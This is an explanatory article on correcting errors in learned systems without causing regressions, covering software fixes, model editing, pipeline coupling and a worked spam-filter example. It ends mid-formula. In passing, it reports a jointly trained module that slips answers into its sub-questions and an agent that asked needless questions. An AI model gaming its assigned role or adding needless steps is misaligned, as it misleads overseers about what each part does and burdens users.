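# Correcting errors in learned systems without introducing new ones

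## What it means to correct an error in a learned system

A learned system is a computer program, such as a spam filter, speech recogniser or chatbot, that gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. The people who run these systems discover many errors only after release. A fix is any change to the system that removes an error. In ordinary software, a fix often means changing one line of code. A learned system usually has no single line that causes an error, so it is hard to be sure that removing one wrong answer also removes similar ones, and harder still to be sure that it has not made a right answer wrong. Correctability is the property that would let people fix an observed error so that similar unseen errors also disappear and nothing that worked breaks.

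### Fixing ordinary software

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a customer who spends exactly 50 euros has to pay for delivery. A programmer finds the line that compares the total with 50 and changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". She writes an automatic test to check that an order of exactly 50 euros ships free. Then she reruns the regression suite, the fixed set of tests that her team runs after each change.

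Because she understood the cause and corrected the comparison that every order goes through, her change also corrects orders that nobody has placed yet. The tests add only limited evidence that the change is right. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds that engineers normally use to check a change. Fail-to-pass tests must fail on the old code and pass on the new, while pass-to-pass tests must pass on both. Together they show that the reported error is gone and that whatever the suite covers still works, but they don't show whether the code works on inputs that no test covers.

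Even with all this in place, programmers often get fixes wrong. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. For concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of operations that run at the same time, the figure was 39%. Unfamiliarity with the code contributed, as developers who had never touched the files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

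Some bad fixes are too narrow. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 26 faulty security fixes in the Linux kernel, one of which closed a hole in several filesystems but missed the same hole in another, tmpfs. Others cause new bugs elsewhere. Firefox developers corrected a faulty address on the browser's Passwords page, and the page then opened in the wrong window for anyone who reached it from a pop-up. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026), which reports this case, found that 12.2% of 97,347 changes to Firefox between 2019 and 2025 introduced new bugs. That figure includes new features as well as fixes, so it can't be compared directly with the operating-system figure, and it is probably low because some bugs are never discovered.

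One bad fix can also lead to another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) traced three bugs in a graphics driver. The fix for the first bug caused the second, and the fix for the second caused the third. The chain took 290 days to clear, and the driver's main developer pleaded against "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

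Coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code on their own, have the same problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten of them chains of 20 successive requests from real open-source projects. Depending on the agent, 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain broke at least one test that had previously passed. In a further experiment, the agents were told when a request had failed and given one round to repair it. This raised the share of chains they completed by 1 to 22 percentage points, but it also raised the share with a broken test by 3 to 9 points.

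All of this happens in code that people can read.

### What training produces

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A neural network takes an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photo, and puts it through layers of multiplication by weights and addition to produce numbers that represent an answer. Training sets the weights. It typically starts with random weights and a set of examples whose right answers are known. A program computes how far the model's output is from the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many examples until the difference is small. Nobody chooses any individual weight, and an engineer generally can't point to one that holds the rule about 50 euros.

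The purpose of training is to produce a model that gives right answers on inputs it was not trained on, an ability usually called generalisation. Researchers estimate it by holding back some examples as a test set and measuring the trained model's accuracy, which is the share of those examples it gets right.

An engineer who finds an error in a finished model can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. She can also edit it by changing the weights directly, or in a chosen place, without general retraining. Either way, she is changing weights that the model also uses for other inputs. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that in most neural networks the output for any one input depends on all the weights.

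### Three requirements

A good fix must remove the observed error, remove unobserved errors of the same kind, and preserve whatever worked before. *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2021) sets nearly this standard for medical imaging: a model counts as repaired if it succeeds on unseen cases of the failure type and keeps its performance on the cases it already got right.

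Measuring a fix requires knowing its scope, the set of inputs on which the output ought to change. Its generalisation is how far it also corrects the outputs for inputs in that scope that the engineer did not use to make it. Its locality is how far it leaves outputs outside the scope unchanged. A regression is an input that the system handled correctly before a change and wrongly after it.

Each requirement is easy to meet by giving up another. For example, a lookup table placed in front of the model could return "pedestrian" for the exact photo the model misclassified and run the model as before on every other input. This fixes the error without changing any other output. But as Sinitsin and colleagues note, the table is useless when the same object appears from another angle or the same question is worded differently.

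Unrestricted retraining tends to go wrong in the opposite direction. Henn and colleagues took a model that located catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts, sorted its failures into six types, and fine-tuned it on one type at a time. On unseen failures of the same type, accuracy rose from zero to between 0.64 and 0.99, depending on the type. The fine-tuning therefore met the first two requirements reasonably well, but it ruined the model, because accuracy on the cases that the original model had got right fell from 1.00 to 0.32.

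Newer methods still trade off correcting errors against preserving right answers. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, corrected errors in models that answer questions about medical scans. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, the model LLaVA-Med gave the desired answer on 96% of the targeted errors, and the correction carried over to 95% of the wrong answers on similar images. But the model kept only 3% of the right answers it had given to other questions about the same images. GRACE, a method that stores corrections beside the model and applies one only when an input comes close to a stored case, often preserved right answers but corrected few wrong ones. With the model BioMed-Qwen, it preserved 88% of the right answers and corrected 7% of the wrong ones when the scanner or the view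 changed.

### Ten inputs before and after a fix

In an invented example, a model converts handwritten digits on forms into numbers, and a clerk notices that it returned 4 for a seven with a bar across the stem, the way many Europeans write it. An engineer fine-tunes the model on that one image, then compares its outputs on ten digits before and after the change.

| No. | Handwritten digit | Right answer | Before | After |
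|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barred seven, the clerk's example | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | Barred seven, another writer | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | Barred seven, thick pen | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | Barred seven, steep slant | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Plain seven | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | Four with a closed top | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | Four with an open top | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | Smudged nine | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | Two | 2 | 2 | 2 |

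The scope is the barred sevens, inputs 1 to 4. Input 1 was used to make the fix, so only the other three can test generalisation. The fix corrected two of them, giving a generalisation score of 2 out of 3. Six inputs lie outside the scope, and four of them kept their old output, giving a locality score of 4 out of 6.

The only regression is the open-topped four. The smudged nine also changed, but from one wrong answer to another. That change still lowers locality as defined in *HoReN* (2026), which presents a method for making many edits to one model, because that definition compares the old output with the new one regardless of the right answer. Zhu and colleagues define locality differently, counting only answers that were right before the edit, so their score excludes the nine and is 4 out of 5 for the same table.

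Accuracy, meanwhile, rose from 5 in 10 to 7 in 10. On a fixed test set, the change in accuracy is simply

(errors corrected − regressions) ÷ number of inputs,

here (3 − 1) ÷ 10. Now imagine another fix that corrects numbers 1 and 2 and alters nothing else. It gives (2 − 0) ÷ 10, the same rise, with no regression at all. Nobody could tell the two fixes apart from their accuracy, though a person whose postcode contains an open-topped four would notice the difference. To see it, one has to compare old and new outputs input by input and count the regressions separately (as a share of all test inputs, they make up the negative flip rate, here 1 in 10).

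The same thing happens with real models. When Henn and colleagues fine-tuned their catheter model on all its failures mixed with cases it already got right, overall accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78, but accuracy on the previously correct cases fell from 1.00 to 0.86. That is roughly eight new errors per hundred test cases. A new version with a better average can also cause more regressions than the old one. In *TensorBench* (2026), a test of coding agents on a numerical computing framework, Codex 5.4 had a higher pass rate than Codex 5.3, but 36.7% of its patches broke at least one existing test, compared with 28.1% for the older version.

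### Who decides the scope

All these counts depend on where the scope ends. Suppose the engineer decides that the steeply slanted seven is so badly written that the model may keep returning 4 for it. Generalisation then becomes 2 out of 2 and locality 5 out of 7, although the model's outputs haven't changed.

In the online shop, a sentence on the website defined the correct rule as 50 euros or more. Larger programs may have a written specification, or contracts that state what each component must provide to the others. Learned tasks rarely have anything similar. People train a model to recognise sevens largely because nobody has managed to write down which patterns of ink are sevens.

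One approach is to apply a correction to similar inputs. Raman, Svore and colleagues proposed an early method of "correctable learning" in *Learning from Our Mistakes*. Given an incorrect example, their algorithm samples data near it and learns a new local model for that region. But similar inputs can need different answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a model that was corrected to report consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, on one patient's scan. Three months later the patient was healthy, but the edited model also reported consolidation on the follow-up scan, which the unedited model had classified correctly.

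Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, instead define scope as the set of inputs whose true answer the edit affects. In their example, from Boris Johnson's time in office, an edit that makes him the answer to "Who is the UK PM?" should also change the model's answer to whether Theresa May is prime minister, even though that question has a different form and a different answer. A correction about the class of one warship should leave the answer about another warship unchanged, even though the two questions are almost identically worded. This definition is better, but someone still has to apply it. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous, and they train their editor on examples marked as inside or outside it, so whoever assembles those examples decides the scope.

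For some corrections, even a careful person could not say what else should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask where the British prime minister lives if a model learns that it is no longer 10 Downing Street. Several answers fit, with little reason to prefer one. They also want benchmarks for error correction to specify which errors people want to fix and which models are likely to have them. Without that information, a score for generalisation or locality is hard to interpret.

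Engineers and researchers have tried to meet the three requirements in several cases. The first are a captioning pipeline, retrained classifiers and a single edited fact, followed by thousands of edits in one language model and small networks repaired with a mathematical proof. The last are an agent that asked needless questions and a chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

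## Why systems built from learned parts need correctable parts

In many systems, another program uses a model's output before any person sees it. A self-driving car may pass one model's distance estimates to a second model that looks for pedestrians. An error in the distances then gives the pedestrian detector bad input, and sometimes a fix to the distance model does too. The more parts a system has, the more it matters that engineers can correct one without disrupting the others.

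The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. People build large systems out of parts, because nobody can design or check the whole at once.
2. A part that gets its behaviour from training makes errors, and nobody can list them all in advance.
3. If the system is to become reliable, people therefore have to find its errors and fix them.
4. Fixing errors makes a system more reliable only if the average fix removes more errors than it adds.

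So the parts must be correctable, at least to the extent that fixing them does more good than harm.

No single publication appears to state the whole argument. Léon Bottou's 2015 conference lecture, *Two big challenges in machine learning*, explained why trained models are awkward to use as parts of large systems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) described how a change to one learned part spreads to others. Raman and colleagues had already proposed measuring how correctable a learning algorithm is.

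Small error rates add up quickly in a system with many learned parts. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) reports that Baidu's self-driving system Apollo contains 18 trained models. If each model were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all 18 would be right at once only about 83% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real errors aren't independent and a later part sometimes masks an earlier mistake.

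The claim that errors need repair is easier to question. A company could instead train a better part from scratch, but replacing a part to remove an error is itself a fix, and it can cause regressions like any other. The company could also leave the errors in place and have someone catch them, which works where wrong outputs are easy to recognise and few enough to check.

### How many fixes it takes

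Suppose a system has 1,000 types of error, and each fix removes *r* types and adds *a* new ones. Each fix lowers the total by *r* − *a*, so removing all the types takes 1,000 ÷ (*r* − *a*) fixes.

| Types removed per fix | Types added per fix | Fixes needed | New types added along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 | The total never falls | No limit |
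| 5 | 0.9 | About 244 | About 220 |

If a system starts with 1,000 errors, and each fix removes only the reported error and adds 0.9 new ones on average, removing every error takes 10,000 rounds. Along the way, users run into 9,000 errors that weren't there at the start. If each fix also removes four similar errors, it takes about 244 rounds, even though each fix still adds 0.9 new errors.

Carelessness also matters less when fixes are broad. If the damage per fix rises from 0.9 to 0.95, an engineer making narrow fixes needs 20,000 of them instead of 10,000, while one making broad fixes needs 247 instead of 244. An engineer who can't measure regressions precisely is therefore much better off with fixes that generalise.

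The formula is optimistic because it assumes that every fix is as productive as the last, and the final errors may well have nothing in common. If each fix removes five error types until 200 are left, and only one after that, the first 800 types take about 195 fixes and the last 200 take another 2,000. The formula also gives every error type equal weight, although a fix that removes a rare error and adds a common one makes the system worse.

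Real fixes can cause fewer than 0.9 new errors for each one they remove. Henn and colleagues' mixed fine-tuning caused about eight new errors per hundred cases and corrected about 27, a ratio of 0.3. This ratio counts test cases because nobody has a list of types.

### Weak contracts

Engineers usually limit the damage by relying on specifications. Bottou counts about 30,000 parts in a car and about 3 million in an airplane. An airplane's designer doesn't work out the alloy and thread of each screw, because standard screws come with a known size and strength. But a specification sometimes leaves out details that matter, such as the complicated ways an engine's cooling assembly can hold heat. Bottou calls these cases leaks, and he thinks they limit how complex a machine people can build.

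A software module can come with a contract, a statement of what it will do for every permitted input. A programmer who knows the contract doesn't need to read the module. Because programmers can know less about the inside of each module, they can build larger systems, which helps explain how the Debian operating system could reach about 400 million lines of code.

A trained model offers only what Bottou calls a weak contract. He imagines a product that recognises 1,000 kinds of object "with less than 1% errors". That figure applies to one set of test images, and it no longer holds if the customer's images are different. Bottou compares two programmers who each use a component in an inventive way. The first succeeds with a sorting routine because it sorts any data it gets. The second gives an object recogniser images unlike the test images and gets nonsense back. Bottou adds that collecting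 new data and retraining may or may not help.

Without a firm contract for a model's behavior, other parts end up fitted to what the model actually does, including its mistakes. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, call the result CACE, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their cases, a model takes in a miscalibrated signal. If the signal is always 10% too high, for example, training will fit the model to compensate. If somebody then corrects the signal without telling the model's owners, the model keeps compensating and its results become too low. One remedy is to keep using a frozen copy of the old signal until someone has checked the new one, but this means working with stale data and maintaining several versions.

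Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades. A team needs a model slightly different from an existing one, so it trains a small add-on that adjusts the old model's output. Later, another team trains an add-on to the add-on. This can lead to an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. To avoid this, the team can train the original model to make the adjustment itself, or accept the extra work of building a separate one. They write from experience and don't count how often any of this happens.

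Coupling can also hide the value of a good fix. In an example of Bottou's, a red team writes the code that chooses recommendations for a website, and it shows a few random ones to find out what else people might like. A blue team writes the code that sets fonts. Its model learns that some recommendations get few clicks and shows them in smaller type, so they get even fewer. The red team then sees little to gain from exploring, and whenever it tries an improvement to its model, the test shows a loss. It concludes that its first model was right, and neither team can find the problem by checking its own code.

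Three years before Bottou's lecture, Raman and colleagues had studied the problem within a single model. They defined metrics for comparing how correctable learning algorithms are, to be used alongside the usual measures of performance. Their own algorithm did significantly better than the leading methods of the time on several datasets. But even when a part is easy to correct in isolation, correcting it can disrupt the parts that depend on it.

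### Boiten's objection and a reply

Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University Leicester, doubts that anyone can correct large neural networks in the way the argument requires. In formal software engineering, he says, people can understand a system from what its parts mean and how they fit together, so they can build and check the parts separately. A neural network's internal structure doesn't relate to its function in this way, so engineers can test only the whole network, on a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. They also can't say how much of the network their tests have covered, because every computation involves all of it.

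Repair has the same problem. Boiten writes that fixes made by retraining are not localised and that "regression testing is not possible", so new errors are likely and hard to discover. In the table above, *a* is probably large, and nobody can find out how large. He concludes that professionals should keep such systems out of serious applications. He accepts them as components in limited roles where people can reliably detect and manage wrong outputs, and in fields such as weather forecasting, where users never expected certainty.

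The claim about regression testing is too strong if taken literally, because anyone can rerun a fixed set of inputs after a change and count what broke, as Henn and colleagues did. But a clean result on those inputs is little evidence of how the system handles other inputs, and that part of the objection is serious. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a test case for it.

Kästner and colleagues had already answered much of this. They agree that learned parts lack specifications and that this matters. In a program that computes taxes, each component is either right or wrong for a given input, and correcting one can never make the program less correct, though it may expose an existing bug. But they point out that little real software is like this, because most specifications are informal or missing, and even good ones don't account for how components will interact.

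One plugin for the blogging software WordPress replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works as described, but installed together they can mangle a post, because the smiley plugin may replace the last two characters of the weather tag. Telephone engineers had the same problem in the 1990s, when call forwarding and call waiting both applied to the same incoming call on a busy line.

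People still divide such systems into parts because they can't think about the whole at once, and this usually works. Engineers test the assembled system as well as its components. They also isolate components from one another, or set a rule in advance for settling conflicts. For example, if several components of a self-driving car output different speeds, the car can always use the lowest.

This is a good reply to a blanket ban, but it doesn't supply the missing contract. Two teams arguing over badly documented software can usually write down what it ought to do. Kästner and colleagues concede that nobody can do this for most learned parts. The rule about speeds works only because somebody knows that slower is generally safer, and there is no comparable rule for deciding which of two descriptions of a photograph is better.

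### A captioning pipeline

The best-documented early case is a system that describes photographs. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) investigated which of its three separately trained parts was most worth fixing. A visual detector picked words for what was in the picture from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gave each a score. A language model, far simpler than today's chatbots, turned the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compared the captions with the picture and chose one.

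It was often impossible to say which part of the captioning system had failed. The system captioned one photo as a blender sitting on top of a cake, although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of only 0.57, the language model had produced an odd sentence from it, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the low score.

Building improved versions of all three parts would have taken a lot of work, so the researchers simulated them. For 1,000 images, paid online workers corrected a component's output by hand, for example by striking out objects that weren't in the picture. The researchers fed the corrected output to the rest of the pipeline, and workers rated the resulting captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it at least 4 out of 5.

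| What the workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, all fixes | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to start. Correcting the language model alone did little, because most captions with bad language also had other faults. Correcting everything together gained 29.1 percentage points, more than the 27.5 points the three separate gains add up to, so faults in one part were limiting the benefit of fixing another. In one photo, the detector had correctly listed a horse, but the scene was so unusual that none of the language model's sentences described it.

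When workers corrected the activities, giving the language model a more accurate list of verbs, the share of satisfactory captions fell by 0.7 percentage points. That drop could be noise in the ratings, but the raters' average score for language also fell, from 4.51 to 4.43, as did an automatic score that compares captions with ones people wrote. Nushi and colleagues attribute the decline to the language model, which often couldn't form a sensible sentence around the right verb and in one case described a woman "holding an office".

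A non-monotonic error occurs when a component's output gets better and the system's output gets worse. A clear example involves a photo of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer as well, and the system captioned the photo, almost correctly, as a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. Workers then removed "computer" from the list and raised the score of every remaining word to 1.0. The new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear, which was sitting on a keyboard, even though there was no person in the photo.

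This probably happened because "glasses", which had scored only 0.63, now counted as much as "teddy" and "bear", so the captions had to account for it. The language model had learned from ordinary captions, where people wear glasses and teddy bears don't, so the most likely sentence included a person. The detector's uncertainty about the glasses had previously kept this weakness from affecting the caption.

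The workers in this study corrected outputs directly without changing any weights, so the corrections caused no regressions inside the component. Any new errors came from the connections between parts. Retraining the detector would risk both kinds of error.

The study also has a promising example of a broad fix. Workers marked phrases that made captions ungrammatical or absurd, and the researchers discarded every caption containing one. Phrases collected from the 1,000 images eliminated 16.1% of the top captions across the full set of 40,504. Nushi and colleagues didn't have people rate the replacements on the full set, so it's unknown how many were better.

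### When retraining the other parts doesn't help

Retraining the language model on the corrected lists, an obvious response to the teddy bear, might not have been enough. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model can get better by its own measure and still make a model that depends on it worse, even after engineers retrain the dependent model. The paper calls this a self-defeating improvement.

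Wu and colleagues' main example is the kind of system a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates how far each point shifts between them, which gives the point's distance. Other models use the resulting 3D points to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the first model with one whose average error was lower, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained the detectors. The car detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (higher is better), and a car detector of another design lost about as much.

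The cause was a mismatch between the two tasks. Nearby points shift a lot between the images, and distant points shift only a little. The new model was better on large shifts and worse on small ones. Because most cars are far away, it did not improve car detection, even though it scored better on its own task.

For pedestrians, however, one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64, even though the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new distances were more accurate. Its training data also included distant pedestrians, whose 3D points had become noisier, and this seems to have harmed what it learned about near ones. Once Wu and colleagues had worked this out, they trained the detector on nearby pedestrians only, and the new distance model raised its score from 30.53 to 34.20.

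### Pipelines of language models

Many current systems chain several calls to large language models, such as one call to plan and others to search or check. *QUIVER* (2026), which presents a way to measure how disturbances spread through such chains, describes them as the dominant architecture for AI applications in production. It also warns that testing each step on hand-picked inputs doesn't predict how that step will behave in use, because earlier steps may send it quite different inputs.

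Improving one part of a system usually helps the whole. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) took six workflows for coding, mathematics and answering questions, and replaced the model behind one agent at a time with each of five stronger ones. Of the 100 combinations, 89 raised the whole workflow's score, by as much as 27 percentage points. Three changed nothing and eight lowered it, by at most 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. All eight involved the agent that combines candidate answers. These are average scores, so we can't tell from them how many right answers became wrong.

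Corrections aimed at particular mistakes have worked less well. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied agents in which one module rewrites the user's query and a later one, the router, chooses which tool to call next. Their analysis pointed to the router as the main source of failure in three families of agents. Yet adding examples of correct behaviour to the router's prompt made the agents worse, sometimes much worse, while patching the query rewriter in the same way improved them. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a better model made little difference.

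Yoon and Kim hypothesize that each module is adapted to the typical errors of the one before it, and that correcting the router breaks this fit. They call the fit a linguistic contract. If they are right, it is the same coupling that Sculley and colleagues described.

*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what is lost between one call and the next. In its four-stage pipeline for mathematics problems, each stage sees only what the previous stage wrote. With gemma-3-12B, the pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems. When every stage could also see the original problem, it solved 55.5%.

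They then tried showing the problem again to just one stage, in a pipeline where a single handover lost information. Showing it to the stage after the loss worked much better than showing it to the stage before, even though everything later depends on the early stages. With gemma-3-12B, showing it to the stage after the loss gained 23.5 points. Showing it to the stage before the loss was worse than doing nothing for all seven models on one set of problems, by 0.5 to 7 points, and for three of the seven on a second set.

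Yoon and Kim succeeded upstream of the problem, and Bu and colleagues succeeded downstream of it. Nobody seems to have a rule that covers both cases. Bu and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting which stage suffers most, but it failed when they tested it on new pipelines. They now advise measuring one stage at a time.

Something close to a contract worked better. One stage was told to list the quantities in the problem, and telling it to also keep "every relationship stated between them" lowered the loss for all nine models tested on the same set of problems. For gemma-3-12B, the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

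Fixes that are harmless individually can do damage together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that keeps revising itself after release. In one run it adopted seven changes at once, each of them safe on its own. Afterwards it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, whereas before it had been better at recognising fakes. Ten more rounds of revision didn't restore the earlier balance.

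*PROTEA* (Kawamura, Waki and Tateno, 2026) presents a tool that scores the output of each step, suggests a change to the prompt of a weak one, and reruns the whole workflow so that the developer can compare results before and after. Using the tool raised the accuracy of a document-inspection workflow from 64.3% to 83.9%. Rerunning everything after each change takes a lot of computation, but it is the most direct way to notice a self-defeating fix.

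### One model instead of many

If the connections between parts cause the trouble, one could remove them by training a single model to do the whole task. Kästner and colleagues note that people divide problems up because their minds are limited, and that learning algorithms, which can set millions of weights at once, don't share this limit. Some entrants in the same captioning competition trained a single model to turn pictures into sentences, and some self-driving car researchers train one to turn raw sensor data into a steering angle.

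Recent results give this view some support. In the experiment by Bu and colleagues, gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call, well above even the pipeline whose stages could all see the problem. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that pipelines without clear roles and checks did worse than one competent model because errors compounded from stage to stage. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) cites several re-evaluations in which teams of agents gained little or nothing over a strong single agent. It adds that a single agent can already handle the usual test problems, so they can't show what a team would contribute on harder work.

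A compromise is to keep the parts but train them together on the final result, though this can lead one part to do another's job. *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane* (2026) examined a system in which one module splits a question into sub-questions and another answers them. Joint training raised the system's accuracy, but the splitting module had started putting the answer in the sub-questions. When the researchers restricted it to its assigned role, 86% of the gain disappeared. An engineer looking for the faulty part in such a system can no longer rely on the parts' labels.

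The first premise of the argument, that large systems consist of parts, doesn't apply to a single model. The other premises still hold, since the model will make errors and people will have to fix them. Workers could read the captioning system's list of words and delete "computer", but a model that goes straight from picture to sentence has no such list. To change its answer, an engineer has to change weights that the model also uses for every other picture.

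## Why training gives no guarantee that a fix stays contained

When an engineer adjusts a model's weights to correct one output, other outputs usually change too. In a linear model, the simplest kind of learned system, she can calculate exactly how much each one will change.

### One correction in a spam filter

Suppose a spam filter describes each email with three numbers: how much the email mentions prizes, how familiar the sender is, and how many links it contains. The filter multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and marks the email as spam if the total is positive. Training has set the weights to *w* = (1, −2, 1), so prizes and links raise the total and a familiar sender lowers it.

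A criminal then breaks into someone's account and emails all of that person's friends to announce a prize. For this email, *x*ₑ = (1, 1, 0), the score is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, and the filter lets it through. An engineer wants it to score +1, so she has to raise the score by *d* = 2.

The score is the inner product of the weights and the email, written *w*·*x*. If she changes the weights by Δ, the score of any email *x* changes by Δ·*x*, so she needs Δ·*x*ₑ = *d*. Many changes satisfy this, and she picks the smallest, hoping to disturb little else. She can split any Δ into a part that points along *x*ₑ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has an inner product of zero with *x*ₑ, so it does nothing for the email she is fixing and only makes the change bigger. Without it, she gets

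Δ = *d* *x*ₑ ÷ (*x*ₑ·*x*ₑ),

and the score of any other email *x* moves by

*d* (*x*ₑ·*x*) ÷ (*x*ₑ·*x*ₑ).

Here *x*ₑ·*x*ₑ = 2, so Δ = (1, 1, 0) and the new weights are (2, −1, 1). A prize now raises an email's score more, and a familiar sender lowers it less. Fine-tuning on this one email until it scored +1 would give the same weights, because each ordinary training step on a linear model moves the weights along the input.

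| Email | Numbers | Spam? | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize, hacked account (*x*ₑ) | (1, 1, 0) | Yes | −1 | 1 |
| Similar prize, hacked account | (1, 0.9, 0.1) | Yes | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Colleague's list of links | (0, 1, 1.2) | No | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stranger's link | (0, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The fix generalises to the similar prize email, whose inner product with *x*ₑ is 1.9. It also sends the colleague's email to the spam folder, because its inner product with *x*ₑ is 1. The stranger's email has nothing in common with *x*ₑ, so its score doesn't change. Generalisation and regression come from the same term in the formula, so the engineer can't remove the coupling between inputs without going back to the lookup table.

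She wants the inner product to be large for emails inside the scope of the fix and zero for those outside it. Whether she gets this depends on how the filter describes emails. Suppose it also recorded whether the sender had logged in from an unusual place, and this feature's weight was still 0. Both hacked-account emails would have a 1 for this feature, and the colleague's email would have a 0. The same formula would then raise the colleague's score by only 0.67, to −0.13, so that email would stay in the inbox. The similar prize email's score would still rise, to 1.23.

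### Protecting inputs

If the engineer knows about the colleague's email in advance, she can protect it. She takes the direction *x*ₑ and subtracts the part that points along the colleague's email *p*, an operation called projection:

*x*ₑ − (*x*ₑ·*p* ÷ *p*·*p*) *p* = (1, 1, 0) − (1 ÷ 2.44)(0, 1, 1.2) ≈ (1, 0.59, −0.49).

A change in this direction leaves the colleague's score at exactly −0.8. She scales the change up until *x*ₑ reaches +1, which gives weights of about (2.26, −1.26, 0.38). The similar prize email is still fixed, with a score of 1.16. But the stranger's email, which the plain fix didn't change, falls from 1 to 0.38. The filter still gives familiar senders less credit than it used to, and it offsets this in the colleague's score by giving links less weight.

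The stranger's email is still in the spam folder, but others near it may not be. An email with a link from a slightly familiar sender, (0, 0.4, 1), was correctly classified with a score of 0.2. The plain fix would have raised that score to 0.6, but the projected fix lowers it to −0.12 and misclassifies the email.

She can protect the stranger's email as well. The only weight she can still change is then the one on prizes, and raising it gives (3, −2, 1), which gets all four emails in the table right. But if she also keeps a close friend's genuine news of a prize, (1, 1.2, 0), at its score of −1.4, she can't correct *x*ₑ, because *x*ₑ equals the friend's email minus 0.2 times the colleague's plus 0.24 times the stranger's. If those three scores stay fixed, the score of *x*ₑ has to be −1.4 + 0.16 + 0.24 = −1, whatever the weights.

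Each protected input removes one direction in which the weights can move, unless it is a linear combination of inputs already protected. A linear model with *n* weights therefore can't learn anything more once *n* independent inputs are protected. AlphaEdit, a method for making many edits to a language model, uses a projection of this kind.

The engineer could let the scores change as long as they stay on the right side of zero. Weights of (7, −6, 1) classify all five emails correctly, including the friend's. But this change is about five times as large as the original one, and any weights that met her requirement would have to move a long way, with the first above 6 and the second below −5. Large changes tend to misclassify emails that nobody thought to protect. For example, an email from a hacked account sending many links, (0, 1, 3), scored 1 at the start and now scores −3.

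The engineer could also fix the emails in turn. After the plain fix, she could restore the colleague's score to −0.8. This lowers the score of *x*ₑ from 1 to 0.59, so she fixes *x*ₑ again, which raises the colleague's score to −0.6, and so on. The process resembles the chain of regression fixes in the Linux graphics driver, except that it works. Each time she restores the colleague's score, *x*ₑ falls less, to 0.59, then 0.92, then 0.98, and the weights approach those she got by projection. This is Kaczmarz's method, published in 1937, and *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) relates it to teaching a model a sequence of tasks. It works because the engineer kept both emails and some set of weights suits both.

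### From single inputs to whole tasks

Researchers usually study this problem as continual learning, in which a model learns one task after another. Losing performance on earlier tasks is called forgetting. In these terms, a fix is a small new task, and the regressions it causes are forgetting.

Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, extends the calculation from single inputs to a whole old task. He considers a network whose early layers stay fixed, so that only a final linear layer learns. If that layer had learned the old task perfectly, a weight change of Δ raises its error by

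½ Δᵀ Σ Δ,

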